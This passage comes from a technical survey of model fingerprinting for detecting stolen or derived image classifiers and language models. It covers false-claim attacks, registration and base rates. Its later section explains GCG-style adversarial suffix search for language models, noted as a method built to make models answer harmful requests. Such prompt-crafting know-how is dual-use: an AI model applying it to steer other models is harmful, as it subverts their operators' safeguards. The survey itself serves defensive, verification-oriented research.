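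Li and colleagues had already seen the same difficulty in their own collection, where the methods they compared with ModelDiff also missed the stolen copies. Comparing the two models' internal features, which requires access to the weights, identified only half of the distilled copies and did not work on stolen copies with a different architecture. They described stealing as almost equivalent to retraining, because the protected model only supplies the training data.

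### Why the columns are hard to compare

The table seems to show that copies are much harder to detect when the thief sees only labels than when the thief sees probabilities. Part of that difference may come from how Li and colleagues made their copies. Judging by the models in ModelReuse, Godinot and colleagues seem to have counted its distilled models as trained on probabilities and its stolen ones as trained on labels. If so, the models in the two columns also differ in architecture and in access to the protected model's features.

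SACBench allows a cleaner comparison because Guan and colleagues used the same four architectures for both types of copy. IPGuard's AUC was the same for both, so returning only labels may protect a thief's source less well than the table suggests.

The last column has a similar problem. SAC caught every adversarially trained copy but only 59% of the ordinary copies trained on labels, although adversarial training should make a copy harder to catch. This is probably because the adversarially trained copies all come from SACBench, while the ordinary ones come from both SACBench and ModelReuse. Guan and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.00 for SAC on SACBench's ordinary label-trained copies. If SAC did about as well on them here, its detection rate on the ModelReuse copies must have been well below 59%.

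The figures for transferred copies also come from SACBench alone. They probably mainly cover copies adapted to distorted pictures of the same ten classes, because IPGuard compares labels and can't be expected to catch copies whose classes have changed.

### A baseline made of natural mistakes

Godinot and colleagues call their baseline the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Models that label a picture correctly all give the same answer, but models that get it wrong can give many different answers. The owner sends the suspect model a natural picture that the protected model mislabels, and the test flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong label.

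An exact copy repeats all of the protected model's mistakes, so the test always flags it. One query clears any other suspect with probability $\delta_C$, the share of those mistakes on which the two models disagree. If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of pictures, $\delta_C$ is at least one half by the bound given earlier, while a random picture would clear the suspect with probability 15%.

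The difference grows quickly with more queries. Suppose the owner draws ten pictures at random from the protected model's mistakes and flags the suspect only if it repeats all ten. This test would flag the independent model in the example at most about once in a thousand tests ($0.5^{10}$). If the owner instead drew the ten pictures at random from the whole set, the independent model would match on all ten in about 20% of tests ($0.85^{10}$).

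If the two 90%-accurate models disagree on 10% of pictures or fewer, the bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing. A less accurate suspect has to disagree more often for the bound to be positive. For example, SACBench's protected model and a 77%-accurate independent model must disagree on more than 23% of pictures. The true value of $\delta_C$ can be much higher than the bound, but the owner would have to measure it.

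The guarantee of catching a copy applies only to exact copies. A distilled student that repeats 70% of its teacher's mistakes would match on all ten pictures less than 3% of the time. To catch it, the owner has to require fewer matches, and then test independent models to find out how many of them would also reach the lower threshold. The formula doesn't predict how many mistakes a distilled copy inherits, so the 46% and 78% in the table come only from experiments.

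The method also needs enough pictures that the model gets wrong. A model that is 87% accurate misclassifies about 1,300 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, which is plenty, but an owner with only 100 labelled pictures would find about 13. Guan and colleagues tested a related restriction in SAC by starting each version of the scheme with 100 natural pictures. On copies trained on labels, the version that kept only the protected model's mistakes had an AUC of 0.88, while the version that made new pictures by pasting and flipping reached 1.00. They attribute the lower figure to the shortage of pictures.

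### What the baseline's success implies

The baseline needs no gradients, extra models or altered pictures, yet it caught more copies trained on labels than IPGuard, ModelDiff or Zest did. Godinot and colleagues conclude that schemes built on adversarial queries are brittle compared with those that use natural pictures. This fits how a thief's copy learns, since training on the protected model's answers to ordinary pictures teaches the copy many of that model's ordinary mistakes but doesn't require it to match the model's answer at a point that an optimiser found just across the model's boundary.

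However, IPGuard and ModelDiff were the only schemes in the table that used adversarial queries, and Cao and colleagues designed IPGuard to catch altered copies of the weights, not extracted models. Godinot and colleagues did not reimplement conferrable examples, universal perturbations or trajectories, which are all designed to catch extracted copies. Their results show that crafting a query near the decision boundary does not by itself make it better than a natural input that the model misclassifies, but a search that takes account of distilled copies might still do better.

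Natural and crafted queries also work well together. Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from pictures that the protected model got wrong, instead of the original starting pictures, many of which the model labels correctly and with confidence. With this change, IPGuard caught ten percentage points more of the copies on ModelReuse.

Godinot and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the benchmarks favour the baseline because their pairs are too easy to separate. SACBench's related and unrelated pairs are well separated on the protected model's mistakes, and the distances between its models vary less than in ModelReuse, which suggests that SACBench lacks diversity. SAC and the baseline both rely on these mistakes, so they benefit most from this separation. Guan and colleagues introduced SAC and SACBench together, and Godinot and colleagues find SACBench especially well suited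 to SAC.

Easy pairs probably inflate the baseline's detection rates on SACBench, but its advantage over IPGuard doesn't depend on them. On ModelReuse, where the pairs are harder to separate, the baseline matched the best existing scheme on dogs and beat it on flowers.

### How many queries each scheme gets

The comparison gave every scheme the same budget of 100 queries. Zest normally uses at least ten times as many, so an owner who can send more might get better results from it. A larger budget would have made little difference for most schemes, because detection rates levelled off at about 50 queries on ModelReuse and 100 on SACBench. Where they levelled off depended more on the collection than on the scheme. Schemes that used natural mistakes varied less between runs than schemes that used adversarial queries, especially on SACBench.

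Other comparisons allow each scheme the same number of queries or fingerprints. Geng and colleagues allowed 200 queries per scheme, a twentieth of the number that Xu and colleagues used for trajectories on CIFAR-100. In the LiteGuard experiments, Yang and colleagues gave every scheme 100 fingerprints, but a fingerprint is a single query for IPGuard and can be a chain of 40 for trajectories. Trajectories did best on distilled CIFAR-100 copies in those experiments, though they may have used many more queries.

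### Newer comparisons

The comparisons from 2026 use new collections of models, so their results don't directly update the rates in the table. They mostly report AUC, which is hard to convert into a detection rate. If the scores of derived and independent models follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.80 means catching about a third of the derived models at a false positive rate of 5%, and about one in eight at 1%. Under the same assumption, an AUC of 0.62 means catching about 11% at a false positive rate of 5%.

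The natural-mistakes baseline does less well in these collections. In Yang and colleagues' AnaFP experiments, its AUC on distilled CIFAR-10 copies was 0.62, lower than those of trajectories, universal perturbations and AnaFP (0.76). Its AUC on adversarially trained copies was only 0.63, although Godinot and colleagues had found that it caught 92% of such copies. The difference may arise because the adversarially trained copies in SACBench learned from the protected model's labels, which preserve its mistakes, whereas fine-tuning stolen weights on the true labels would correct many of them.

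Geng and colleagues tested 11 combinations of dataset and protected architecture, mostly with copies that weren't distilled. The baseline, which uses natural mistakes as queries, had a higher overall AUC than IPGuard, universal perturbations and trajectories in five combinations, though usually by less than the variation between runs. IrisFP beat the baseline in all 11. The best crafted queries can therefore do better than natural mistakes, but several well-known schemes don't do so reliably.

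In the LiteGuard experiments, distilled copies were harder to detect than other altered copies. On CIFAR-100, LiteGuard's AUC was 0.79 for distilled copies and at least 0.95 for each of the five other types. For a network that predicts molecular properties, its AUC was 0.65 for distilled copies and between 0.77 and 0.98 for the other types. Among the older schemes tested on distilled CIFAR-100 copies, universal perturbations had an AUC of 0.70 and MetaV had 0.60.

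Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) focused on extracted copies in *CREDIT*. For protected CIFAR-10 models with four different architectures, IPGuard's AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 and that of universal perturbations from 0.52 to 0.80. These figures are all multiples of 1/162, which suggests that each came from nine copies and nine independent models. With so few models, an AUC whose true value is 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14, so most of the results are compatible with chance. The protected models also lost accuracy when Shen and colleagues applied these two schemes. Fingerprinting should leave a model unchanged, so their versions must differ from the published ones.

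Their own method reached an AUC of 1.00 for all four architectures, but it solves an easier problem. It measures the mutual information between the two models' internal features, so the tester needs access to the suspect's features and can't rely on queries alone. The owner also has to add noise to the protected model's features before releasing it, so the method can't be used for copies made before the noise was added.

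### What the benchmarks leave out

The ModelReuse and SACBench benchmarks change the suspect model's weights or train it from scratch, but let it answer normally. Godinot and colleagues point out that whoever runs a stolen model can also process its inputs or alter its outputs. Compressing an image may destroy the finely tuned pattern in a crafted query while leaving an ordinary photograph recognisable. Adding noise to the probabilities, or returning only the top few labels, removes information that some tests need. Chen and colleagues' test for copied layers gave many fewer correct verdicts when the suspect cropped its inputs. Ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong should survive such processing better than crafted queries, but neither benchmark tests this.

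A thief who knows about the test can also adapt to it. In either collection, only SACBench's adversarially trained copies come close to this kind of adaptation, and they target schemes with adversarial queries. They were not designed to escape a test based on natural mistakes, so the baseline's 92% is probably too high for a thief who expects that test. Crafted queries also risk being recognized. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that some verification queries can be distinguished from ordinary ones.

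The quality of the extracted copies also matters. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), researchers who study the theft of image classifiers have no common way to report how well an attack worked, and many leave out relevant measures. A benchmark can therefore include poor copies that no thief would want. Li and colleagues found that their stolen models were less accurate than their other copies, so missing one of these stolen models is less serious than missing a copy that performs as well as the original.

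The independent models may also be too easy to tell apart from stolen ones. Li and colleagues' unrelated models had a different public ancestor from the owner's model, or none. An owner is more likely to face a rival who fine-tuned the same public network for the same task, and whose model resembles the owner's without being copied from it. Some benchmarks for language models deal with this. *Stemma* (2026) includes unrelated models with similar architectures and training recipes, among them three groups based on the Qwen family, and reports detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. LeafBench, described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), has 149 language models, including distilled ones and ones with changed system prompts or added document retrieval.

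In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a test for distilled models that handle both text and images still worked, but less well, after changes in how the model was run. Sampling settings such as temperature, which control how random each answer is, reduced its detection rate the most when the false positive rate was held to a strict 1%.

Measuring such a low false positive rate takes far more independent models than most collections contain. Even if a test flags none of SACBench's 20 independent models, its true false positive rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The AnaFP and IrisFP experiments each used 120 independent models, for which the same result would lower that bound to about 2.5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a test would have to flag none of about 300 independent models, and those models would have to be as varied as the independent models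 an owner might suspect.

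## False accusations and what a match proves

A false positive rate measured on a benchmark applies to a real dispute only if the tester is honest and the suspect resembles the benchmark's independent models. But an accuser may choose queries that nearly all models answer alike, or two separately built models may happen to answer alike.

### Matches by accident

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several older schemes on models that were not copied from the protected one. The team trained four image classifiers, using two architectures and two tasks (flowers and dog breeds), and made 12 copies of each. They tested each protected model against the 36 copies of the other three, for 144 tests in total. SAC wrongly flagged 39.6% of them and IPGuard 30.6%, while Zest, MetaV and ModelDiff each flagged between 4% and 8%. These rates depend on the thresholds, but the suspects were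 also harder than usual to tell from real copies, because most came from a model that shared the protected model's architecture or task.

Similar training data alone can cause a match. Dataset inference, another ownership test, measures how far the owner's training pictures lie from the suspect's decision boundaries and compares those distances with the distances for other pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that an independent CIFAR-10 model could score as high as 90 out of 100 on this test, while the lowest-scoring extracted copy got 72.8, so any threshold low enough to flag that copy would also flag the independent model.

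Language models share many mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models. An owner comparing two strong models should therefore expect their wrong answers to match more often than tests on weaker models would suggest.

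Choosing a model from another family doesn't remove the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 language models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal features. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and still 0.26 across them. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

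$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a protected model and a model from another family each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, they would both accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.26$ between their errors, that overlap rises to 8.2%. If the owner sends the other model only the false claims that the protected model accepts, it will accept 41% of them, about twice the 20% expected from unrelated errors.

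Models sometimes appear similar because of how they are scored. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests overlapping training text as one cause. But these correlations are weak evidence that the models resemble one another, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

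### Matches by design

A dishonest accuser can produce a false match deliberately. Liu, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership tests, both watermarks and fingerprints, and found that all of them follow the same basic procedure. The accuser gives a judge a set of queries with the expected answers. If both the accuser's model and the suspect model give those answers, the judge concludes that the suspect is a copy.

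A match shows that a suspect model was derived from the accuser's only if independent models would not give the same answers, and the procedure doesn't check this. A dishonest accuser can therefore look for queries on which most models for the task make the same mistake, such as adversarial examples that transfer widely. An honest owner has to avoid these queries, as in the search for conferrable examples. The dishonest accuser needs data similar to the suspect's training data, but doesn't need access to the suspect model and can prepare the queries before it exists.

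Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried this on four watermarking schemes, dataset inference and conferrable examples. With the threshold halfway between the scores of independent and extracted models, the false claim succeeded against all six schemes on every dataset. For conferrable examples, independent CIFAR-10 models matched on at least 94% of the false accuser's queries, against a threshold of 57.5%. They also made a false claim against Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, without knowing its architecture or training data. Rekognition matched on 68.4% of the queries, above even their strictest threshold of 36%.

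The accuser's model can be clearly worse than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, an accuser with a 75% accurate model could claim one with 86.3% accuracy. Making the queries took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train a few helper models.

Shao and colleagues extended the argument to ModelDiff, Zest and SAC, which compare patterns in the models' answers and don't rely on shared mistakes. Against these methods, the accuser picks unusually easy pictures. Every competent model gives confident answers on them, so the patterns look alike. The table shows the distance from the protected model, where a smaller number means greater similarity.

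| Scheme and task | Independent model, ordinary queries | Independent model, dishonest queries | Average derived model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that all three schemes are vulnerable, but their evidence is stronger for some than for others. With ModelDiff, the dishonestly crafted queries made an independent model look closer to the accuser's model than the average copy did. With Zest, they moved the independent model much closer, though not as close as the average copy. SAC's distances hardly changed, and on dog images it had barely separated copies from independent models even with honest queries. These results are also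 averages, so they don't show how many verdicts would be wrong.

An accuser who picks the inputs can fabricate a match even when the fingerprint uses the models' weights. *SELF* (2025) describes such an attack on HuRef, a weight-based fingerprint for language models. Chosen inputs made the fingerprints of two unrelated models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, highly similar.

### FIT-Print: a target fixed in advance

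Easy pictures work against these schemes because any pattern counts as a match if both models share it. FIT-Print accepts only one pattern, which the owner chooses beforehand. In the main experiments, this pattern is a small logo of a file and a pen, reduced to a 16 × 16 grid and read as 256 values of +1 or −1. The accuser would therefore have to find queries on which all models behave alike in the particular way that spells out the logo.

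The owner starts with ordinary pictures and alters them until the protected model's answers produce the target $F$. If $v_i$ is the number computed for position $i$, the search minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{256} \max(0,\ \epsilon - v_i F_i)$$

Each term reaches zero once $v_i$ has the same sign as $F_i$ and a size of at least $\epsilon$, which is 0.01. Another term keeps the alterations small. The owner also makes several copies of the protected model (five were enough) and includes them in the search so that the pattern will survive fine-tuning, pruning and similar changes.

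There are two ways to compute $v$. FIT-ModelDiff adapts ModelDiff and uses a pair of pictures for each position, an ordinary picture $x_i$ and its altered version $x_i + r_i$:

$$v_i = \cos\left(M(x_i),\ M(x_i + r_i)\right) - \cos(\pi/8)$$

Here $M$ gives the model's output probabilities, and $\cos(\pi/8)$ is about 0.92. A similarity of 0.98 between the two outputs gives a value of +1, while a similarity of 0.60 gives −1. The whole target takes 512 queries.

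FIT-LIME adapts the method behind Zest. It divides the picture into 256 rectangles and uses the linear formula to estimate how much each one contributes to the entropy of the output instead of the probability of a class. Entropy is high when the model is uncertain. Each rectangle gets a value of +1 if showing it makes the model less certain and −1 if it makes the model more certain. The fit has a unique solution only with at least 256 versions of the picture, each with different rectangles hidden.

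To test a suspect, the verifier counts the positions where its values differ from the target. If every position were a coin toss, the probability of at most $d$ mismatches would be

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{256}{j} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256}$$

Shao and colleagues set the limit so that this is below one in a billion, which allows up to 80 mismatches, or 31%.

Both variants flagged all 48 copies and none of the independent models in the 144 tests. The highest mismatch rate among the copies was 22.7%. Eight of the copies were extracted models. IPGuard and ModelDiff each caught four of these, and Zest caught two. This is a strong result, but the copies came from only four original models, so the tests are far from 144 separate trials. Shao and colleagues also acted as a dishonest owner by including independent models in the search. The mismatch rate on the independent suspects hardly changed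 and stayed above the limit.

The one-in-a-billion figure is much less secure because the calculation treats each position as an independent coin toss, with a 50% chance of a mismatch. When the suspect returned only labels, independent models averaged 36.9% mismatches under FIT-ModelDiff. If each position independently had a 36.9% chance of a mismatch, about 3.5% of independent models would fall within the limit. None did in the experiment, but the gap was small. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims.

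Another weakness is that the owner can freely choose the target. Under FIT-ModelDiff, a model that ignores small alterations gives +1 at every position, so an owner who registered a target of almost all +1s could match many models. The experiments used three targets and didn't test this. A verifier would have to reject lopsided targets or assign the target at random.

### Registration, neutral testers and control models

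FIT-Print relies on the owner registering the model, the queries and the target with a trusted third party before any dispute. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) explains why the date matters for a scheme that reads each of a model's two-way answers as one bit. Without registration, a claimant could look at the suspect model's answers first and then label each one 0 or 1 to fit the claim, so any model would match perfectly. To prevent this, the owner deposits a hash, a short code computed from the secret queries and their labelling, with a timestamping service. The hash reveals nothing useful to a thief, but the owner cannot change either the queries or the labelling later without changing the hash.

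Registration stops an accuser from tailoring queries to a known suspect, but queries that transfer to nearly every model can still support a false claim because the accuser can register them before the suspect exists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assumed timestamps throughout their main experiments, and the false claims still succeeded. A registry would also have to count each owner's entries. An owner who registered 100 query sets, each with an independent 5% chance of matching a given innocent model, would have a more than 99% chance of at least one match.

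Registration also has practical drawbacks. Fingerprinting was attractive partly because an owner could start after the theft, but a registration made then is weak evidence. With fingerprints, the owner can at least register only the model and leave the queries until a dispute arises. Shao and colleagues note that no suitable registry exists yet, and suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could run one.

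A neutral judge can run the test so that the accuser doesn't choose the queries. In *iSeal* (2025), which covers fingerprints planted in language models, only a judge may send the prompts. For the fingerprints in this report, the judge could also generate the queries from the registered model. This would prevent the simplest form of cheating, but an accuser might still manipulate the model before registering it. The judge could demand a cryptographic proof of correct procedure, but that proof would have to cover the model's training, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation. Accidental matches could also still occur with an honest judge.

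*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) limits the owner's choice in another way, by using cryptography to tie each prompt to its answer. The owner then trains the model to give those answers. With an ordinary fingerprint, the owner can't fully apply this method because they have to use whatever answers the model already gives.

Control models guard against both accidental matches and fraud. The judge trains independent models for the same task, sends them the accuser's queries, and rejects the claim if they match too. This catches queries that match many unrelated models, but it works only if the accuser registered the queries before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, the accuser can adjust them to match only the suspect, and the controls won't reveal the fraud. The judge also has to keep the controls private, or the accuser can tune the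 queries to avoid matching them.

The controls must resemble the suspect in every way except being copied from the owner's model. If the suspect and the owner's model were both built from the same public model, the controls must be too. For LiteGuard's CIFAR-100 test, Yang and colleagues trained independent models with nine architectures and different random seeds, but they trained them all from scratch, so the set doesn't cover this case.

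A developer who fears false claims could also train their model adversarially. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the match on dishonest queries from 94.3% to 32.5%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. Thieves use the same technique to escape detection, so a judge shouldn't treat adversarial training as a sign of guilt or innocence.

### How many accusations are correct

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 suspect models, of which 10 are derived. The test detects 90% of derived models and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9 of the 10 derived models and about 50 of the 990 independent ones. Only 9 of about 59 accusations are correct, or

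$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

The share of accusations that are right depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of derived models among the suspects. A 5% false positive rate therefore does not mean that 95% of accusations are right.

Lowering the false positive rate to 1% leaves about 10 wrong accusations. If the test still detected 90% of copies, nearly half of all accusations would be correct. But a stricter threshold usually misses more copies. If detection fell to 60%, there would be 6 correct accusations and about 10 wrong ones.

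Testing the flagged models again with new queries will probably not clear an independent model that matched because it shares a public ancestor with the protected model. If errors in the two tests were unrelated, the second test would leave about 8 derived models and 2 or 3 independent ones, but shared ancestry makes the same false match likely in both. The follow-up should therefore use a different kind of evidence.

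Other evidence can also narrow the list before the test. If access records had reduced it to 20 suspects, 10 of them derived, the same test would give an average of 9 correct accusations and 0.5 wrong ones. A match is therefore much stronger evidence against a suspect identified through other evidence than against one found by searching a model-sharing site. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as a screening result, followed by more queries, other evidence and, if necessary, formal adjudication, because a wrong accusation can bring legal costs and damage reputations.

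### From similarity to wrongdoing

Kim and colleagues found that two language models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They both missed the same roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and their answers matched on 99.87% of these, or all but about four. Two Llama models known to be related matched on 97% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between text-unicorn and Palmyra.

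The result is overwhelming evidence that the two models behave similarly on that test. A tester can establish this with only the queries, a record of the answers and a comparison with other models. The match also makes some connection between the two very likely, but it doesn't show which one. One model could derive from the other, both could derive from a third, or the leaderboard could have recorded one model's answers under two names.

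To show that one model was derived from another, an accuser has to rule out other explanations for the match. Most similarity scores are symmetric, so they cannot show which model came first. Registration dates can help establish the order, and suitable controls can make a common ancestor or similar training data a less likely explanation. If a court obtains the suspect's weights, comparing them with the original model's may reveal a fine-tuned or pruned copy. A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher, so the useful evidence is its training data, or records of who collected the teacher's answers.

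An owner can plant a signal in the model's outputs. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests whether a student model learned from such outputs and calculates a p-value that bounds the false positive rate. Like any watermark, the signal has to be in place before the copying, and it can't show how the student's developer got the outputs. The developer might, for example, have trained on answers that a paying customer had posted online.

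A developer may have acted lawfully even if its model is proven to descend from a protected one. The protected model's licence may allow fine-tuning or distillation, or the developer may have bought the model from a supplier who had no right to sell it. Anyone alleging unauthorised use therefore needs the licence or terms of service, and evidence of who obtained the model or its answers and under which agreement.

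Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about their own method, *DistDNA*, which identifies language models from their responses. They write that claims of copied weights, shared ancestry or licence violations need evidence beyond similar responses, and they want the accused to be able to contest the result. An accused developer can't check a test properly without seeing the queries, but a thief who sees them can train the copy to answer differently. An owner who expects more than one dispute therefore needs several registered sets of queries, and should assume that each set is good for only one case.

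## Crafted prompts for recognising copies of language models

The owner of a language model can fingerprint it on the same principle as an image classifier, but text inputs are harder to craft. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them for Llama 2). The owner can only change a token by replacing it with another, and so can't make the small adjustments that are possible with a pixel's brightness.

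The answers are harder to compare too. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The service usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The service also places the user's text inside a template, often with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from whoever runs the service. The tester can't see or change the template or the system prompt.

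Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, show that a system prompt can change the answer used to identify a model. They asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a random string of four digits. With its default system prompt it always answered 4529, but with others it answered 4289, 8273, 4567 or 2341. Three other models always answered 1234, so the question could not distinguish them from one another. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable. OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as GPT-4, probably because its training data included another model's answers.

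### Searching for a prompt

The search starts with a string of arbitrary tokens $x$ and an answer $y$ that the owner wants the protected model to give. With the template $h$ around the prompt, the owner minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid h, x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to give exactly that answer.

To use gradients, the owner represents each token of the prompt as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if each entry increased. If it is 0.3 for the current token and −0.5 for another, replacing the first with the second should lower the loss by about 0.8. The estimate is rough because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The search therefore uses it only to shortlist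 swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. Most of the schemes below use a version of this procedure called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers had developed to make models answer harmful requests. It requires the protected model's weights, but not the suspect's.

A string of tokens can carry a meaning that other models also respond to, unlike the noise in an adversarial image. Gubri and colleagues optimised a suffix on Llama-2-7B-chat to produce the answer 4713. It contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B consistently answered 4713 as well. The researchers therefore banned digits and 445 related words from the suffixes, including number words in six languages. For suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-chat, this lowered the rate at which other models gave the target answer from 3.82% to 0.13%.

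### TRAP

TRAP asks for a random string of digits and adds a suffix that makes the protected model give a number chosen in advance. A model that was unaffected by the suffix and picked at random would give a particular four-digit string about once in 10,000 attempts. Gubri and colleagues run the search for the suffix for 1,500 steps, three times as many as in the original GCG work, so that the suffix overfits to one model.

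With four-digit targets, the suffixes produced the target in 95% of valid answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, 97% from Vicuna-7B and 100% from Guanaco-7B. Other models gave the target at most 0.2% of the time. With five digits, accidental matches were even rarer, but the rate for Llama-2-7B-chat fell to 77%. A suffix that worked on one of these models never worked on the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model.

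This precision suits Gubri and colleagues' goal of telling whether a service runs exactly the owner's model. It is less useful for finding derived models, since a suffix that depends on quirks of one set of weights may stop working if those weights change.

Random sampling also reduces the success rate, especially for longer answers. If each digit of a four-digit target leads its only likely alternative by three logits, then at temperature 1 each digit comes out right with probability 0.95 and the whole number with probability 0.82. At temperature 2, these probabilities fall to 0.82 and 0.45. In Gubri's tests, the suffixes worked at least 81% of the time at temperatures below 1, and at least 90% when the service drew only from the most likely tokens, but they were unreliable under some system prompts.

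A tester can compensate for sampling by repeating the prompt. A prompt that works 45% of the time will work at least once in three attempts 83% of the time. But three attempts also raise an unrelated model's chance of a match from 1% to about 3%, so the threshold has to account for the extra attempts.

### ProFLingo

*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims to detect derived models. Each prompt contains an easy question, such as where the sun rises, preceded by a 32-token prefix that makes the protected model answer wrongly ("north"). The prefix uses only pieces of words and cannot contain the key word of the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues optimise each prefix under two templates at once because they don't know which template the suspect model uses.

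This last step matters a great deal. In tests on the unaltered Llama-2-7b, prompts that an older search method had optimised for a single template worked on 94% of questions with a similar template but only 54% with ChatGPT's template. ProFLingo's prompts worked on at least 92% of questions with each of six templates.

The fingerprint has 50 questions, and a person judges whether each answer matches. For example, "North" counts as a match, but an answer that the sun rises over the Atlantic to the north does not. If the model samples its answers, it gets three attempts. The table shows the share of questions on which suspect models gave the chosen wrong answer.

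| Protected model | Eight fine-tuned models | Eight unrelated models | Same developer, not fine-tuned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 18–58% | 0–4% | Llama-2-13b: 10%; CodeLlama: 6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 14–32% | 0–4% | Mistral-7B-v0.2: 70% |

The two groups don't overlap, but they are only five questions apart. The lowest-scoring fine-tuned Mistral model matched on seven questions, and the highest-scoring unrelated model matched on two. Eight unrelated models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate.

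Mistral-7B-v0.2 matched far more often than any of the models fine-tuned from v0.1, although Jin and colleagues don't count it as derived from v0.1. They suggest that the two had similar training, and argue that the match is harmless because only the original developer could make such a similar model. It is also unclear how much further training makes a model new. CodeLlama's developers started from Llama 2 but trained it on over 500 billion more tokens, so Jin and colleagues don't count it as a fine-tuned copy.

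To see how fast the fingerprint fades, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b with settings chosen to change the weights a lot. The match rate fell from 96% to 62% after 800 examples, then declined more slowly and stayed at or above 24% over 240,000 examples.

### What later tests found

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* reports an average AUC over four protected models of 0.79 for TRAP and 0.89 for ProFLingo. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) got a worse result for TRAP on Llama-3-8B in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. TRAP flagged 60% of fine-tuned and 79% of quantised copies, but also 50% and 59% of the corresponding unrelated models.

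These false positive rates are higher than those of Gubri and colleagues, which were below 1%, but Gubri and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Hu and colleagues counted verdicts on whole models. A lenient rule for flagging models could account for the difference. For example, if an unrelated model has a 0.7% chance of matching each of 100 suffixes, and one match is enough to flag it, the test will flag it about half the time.

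Hu and colleagues' own scheme, LLMPrint, applies IPGuard's idea to the first token of the answer. For each prompt, they pick two tokens and search for a suffix that makes the protected model slightly prefer one of them. If $m$ is the preferred token's lead in logits and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m) + \alpha\,|m|$$

The first term increases the lead and the second keeps it small. With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, the sum is lowest at a lead of about 1.4, which makes the preferred token four times as likely as the other. Another term keeps the rest of the vocabulary less likely than these two tokens. The tester then checks how many of 300 such preferences the suspect model shares.

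LLMPrint flagged between 81% and 98% of the fine-tuned and quantised copies of five protected models, and at most 1.5% of unrelated ones. The suspects included nearly 700 published models, which makes this much stronger evidence than the early tests. But for each protected model, all the unrelated suspects came from just four other base models. If the suspect returns only text, the test also needs 30,000 queries, because it estimates each preference from 100 answers, and a service could easily notice or limit that many. If the service returns probabilities, 300 queries are enough.

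In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make TRAP-like prompts keep working on modified copies of a model by optimising each prompt on several related models and templates at once. When they optimised prompts only on Llama-2-7B, a setup they treat as representative of TRAP, 78% of the prompts worked on that model, 14% on Vicuna and none on CodeLlama. Adding a pruned relative of Llama-2-7B and a second template to the search raised these figures to 98%, 56% and 12%.

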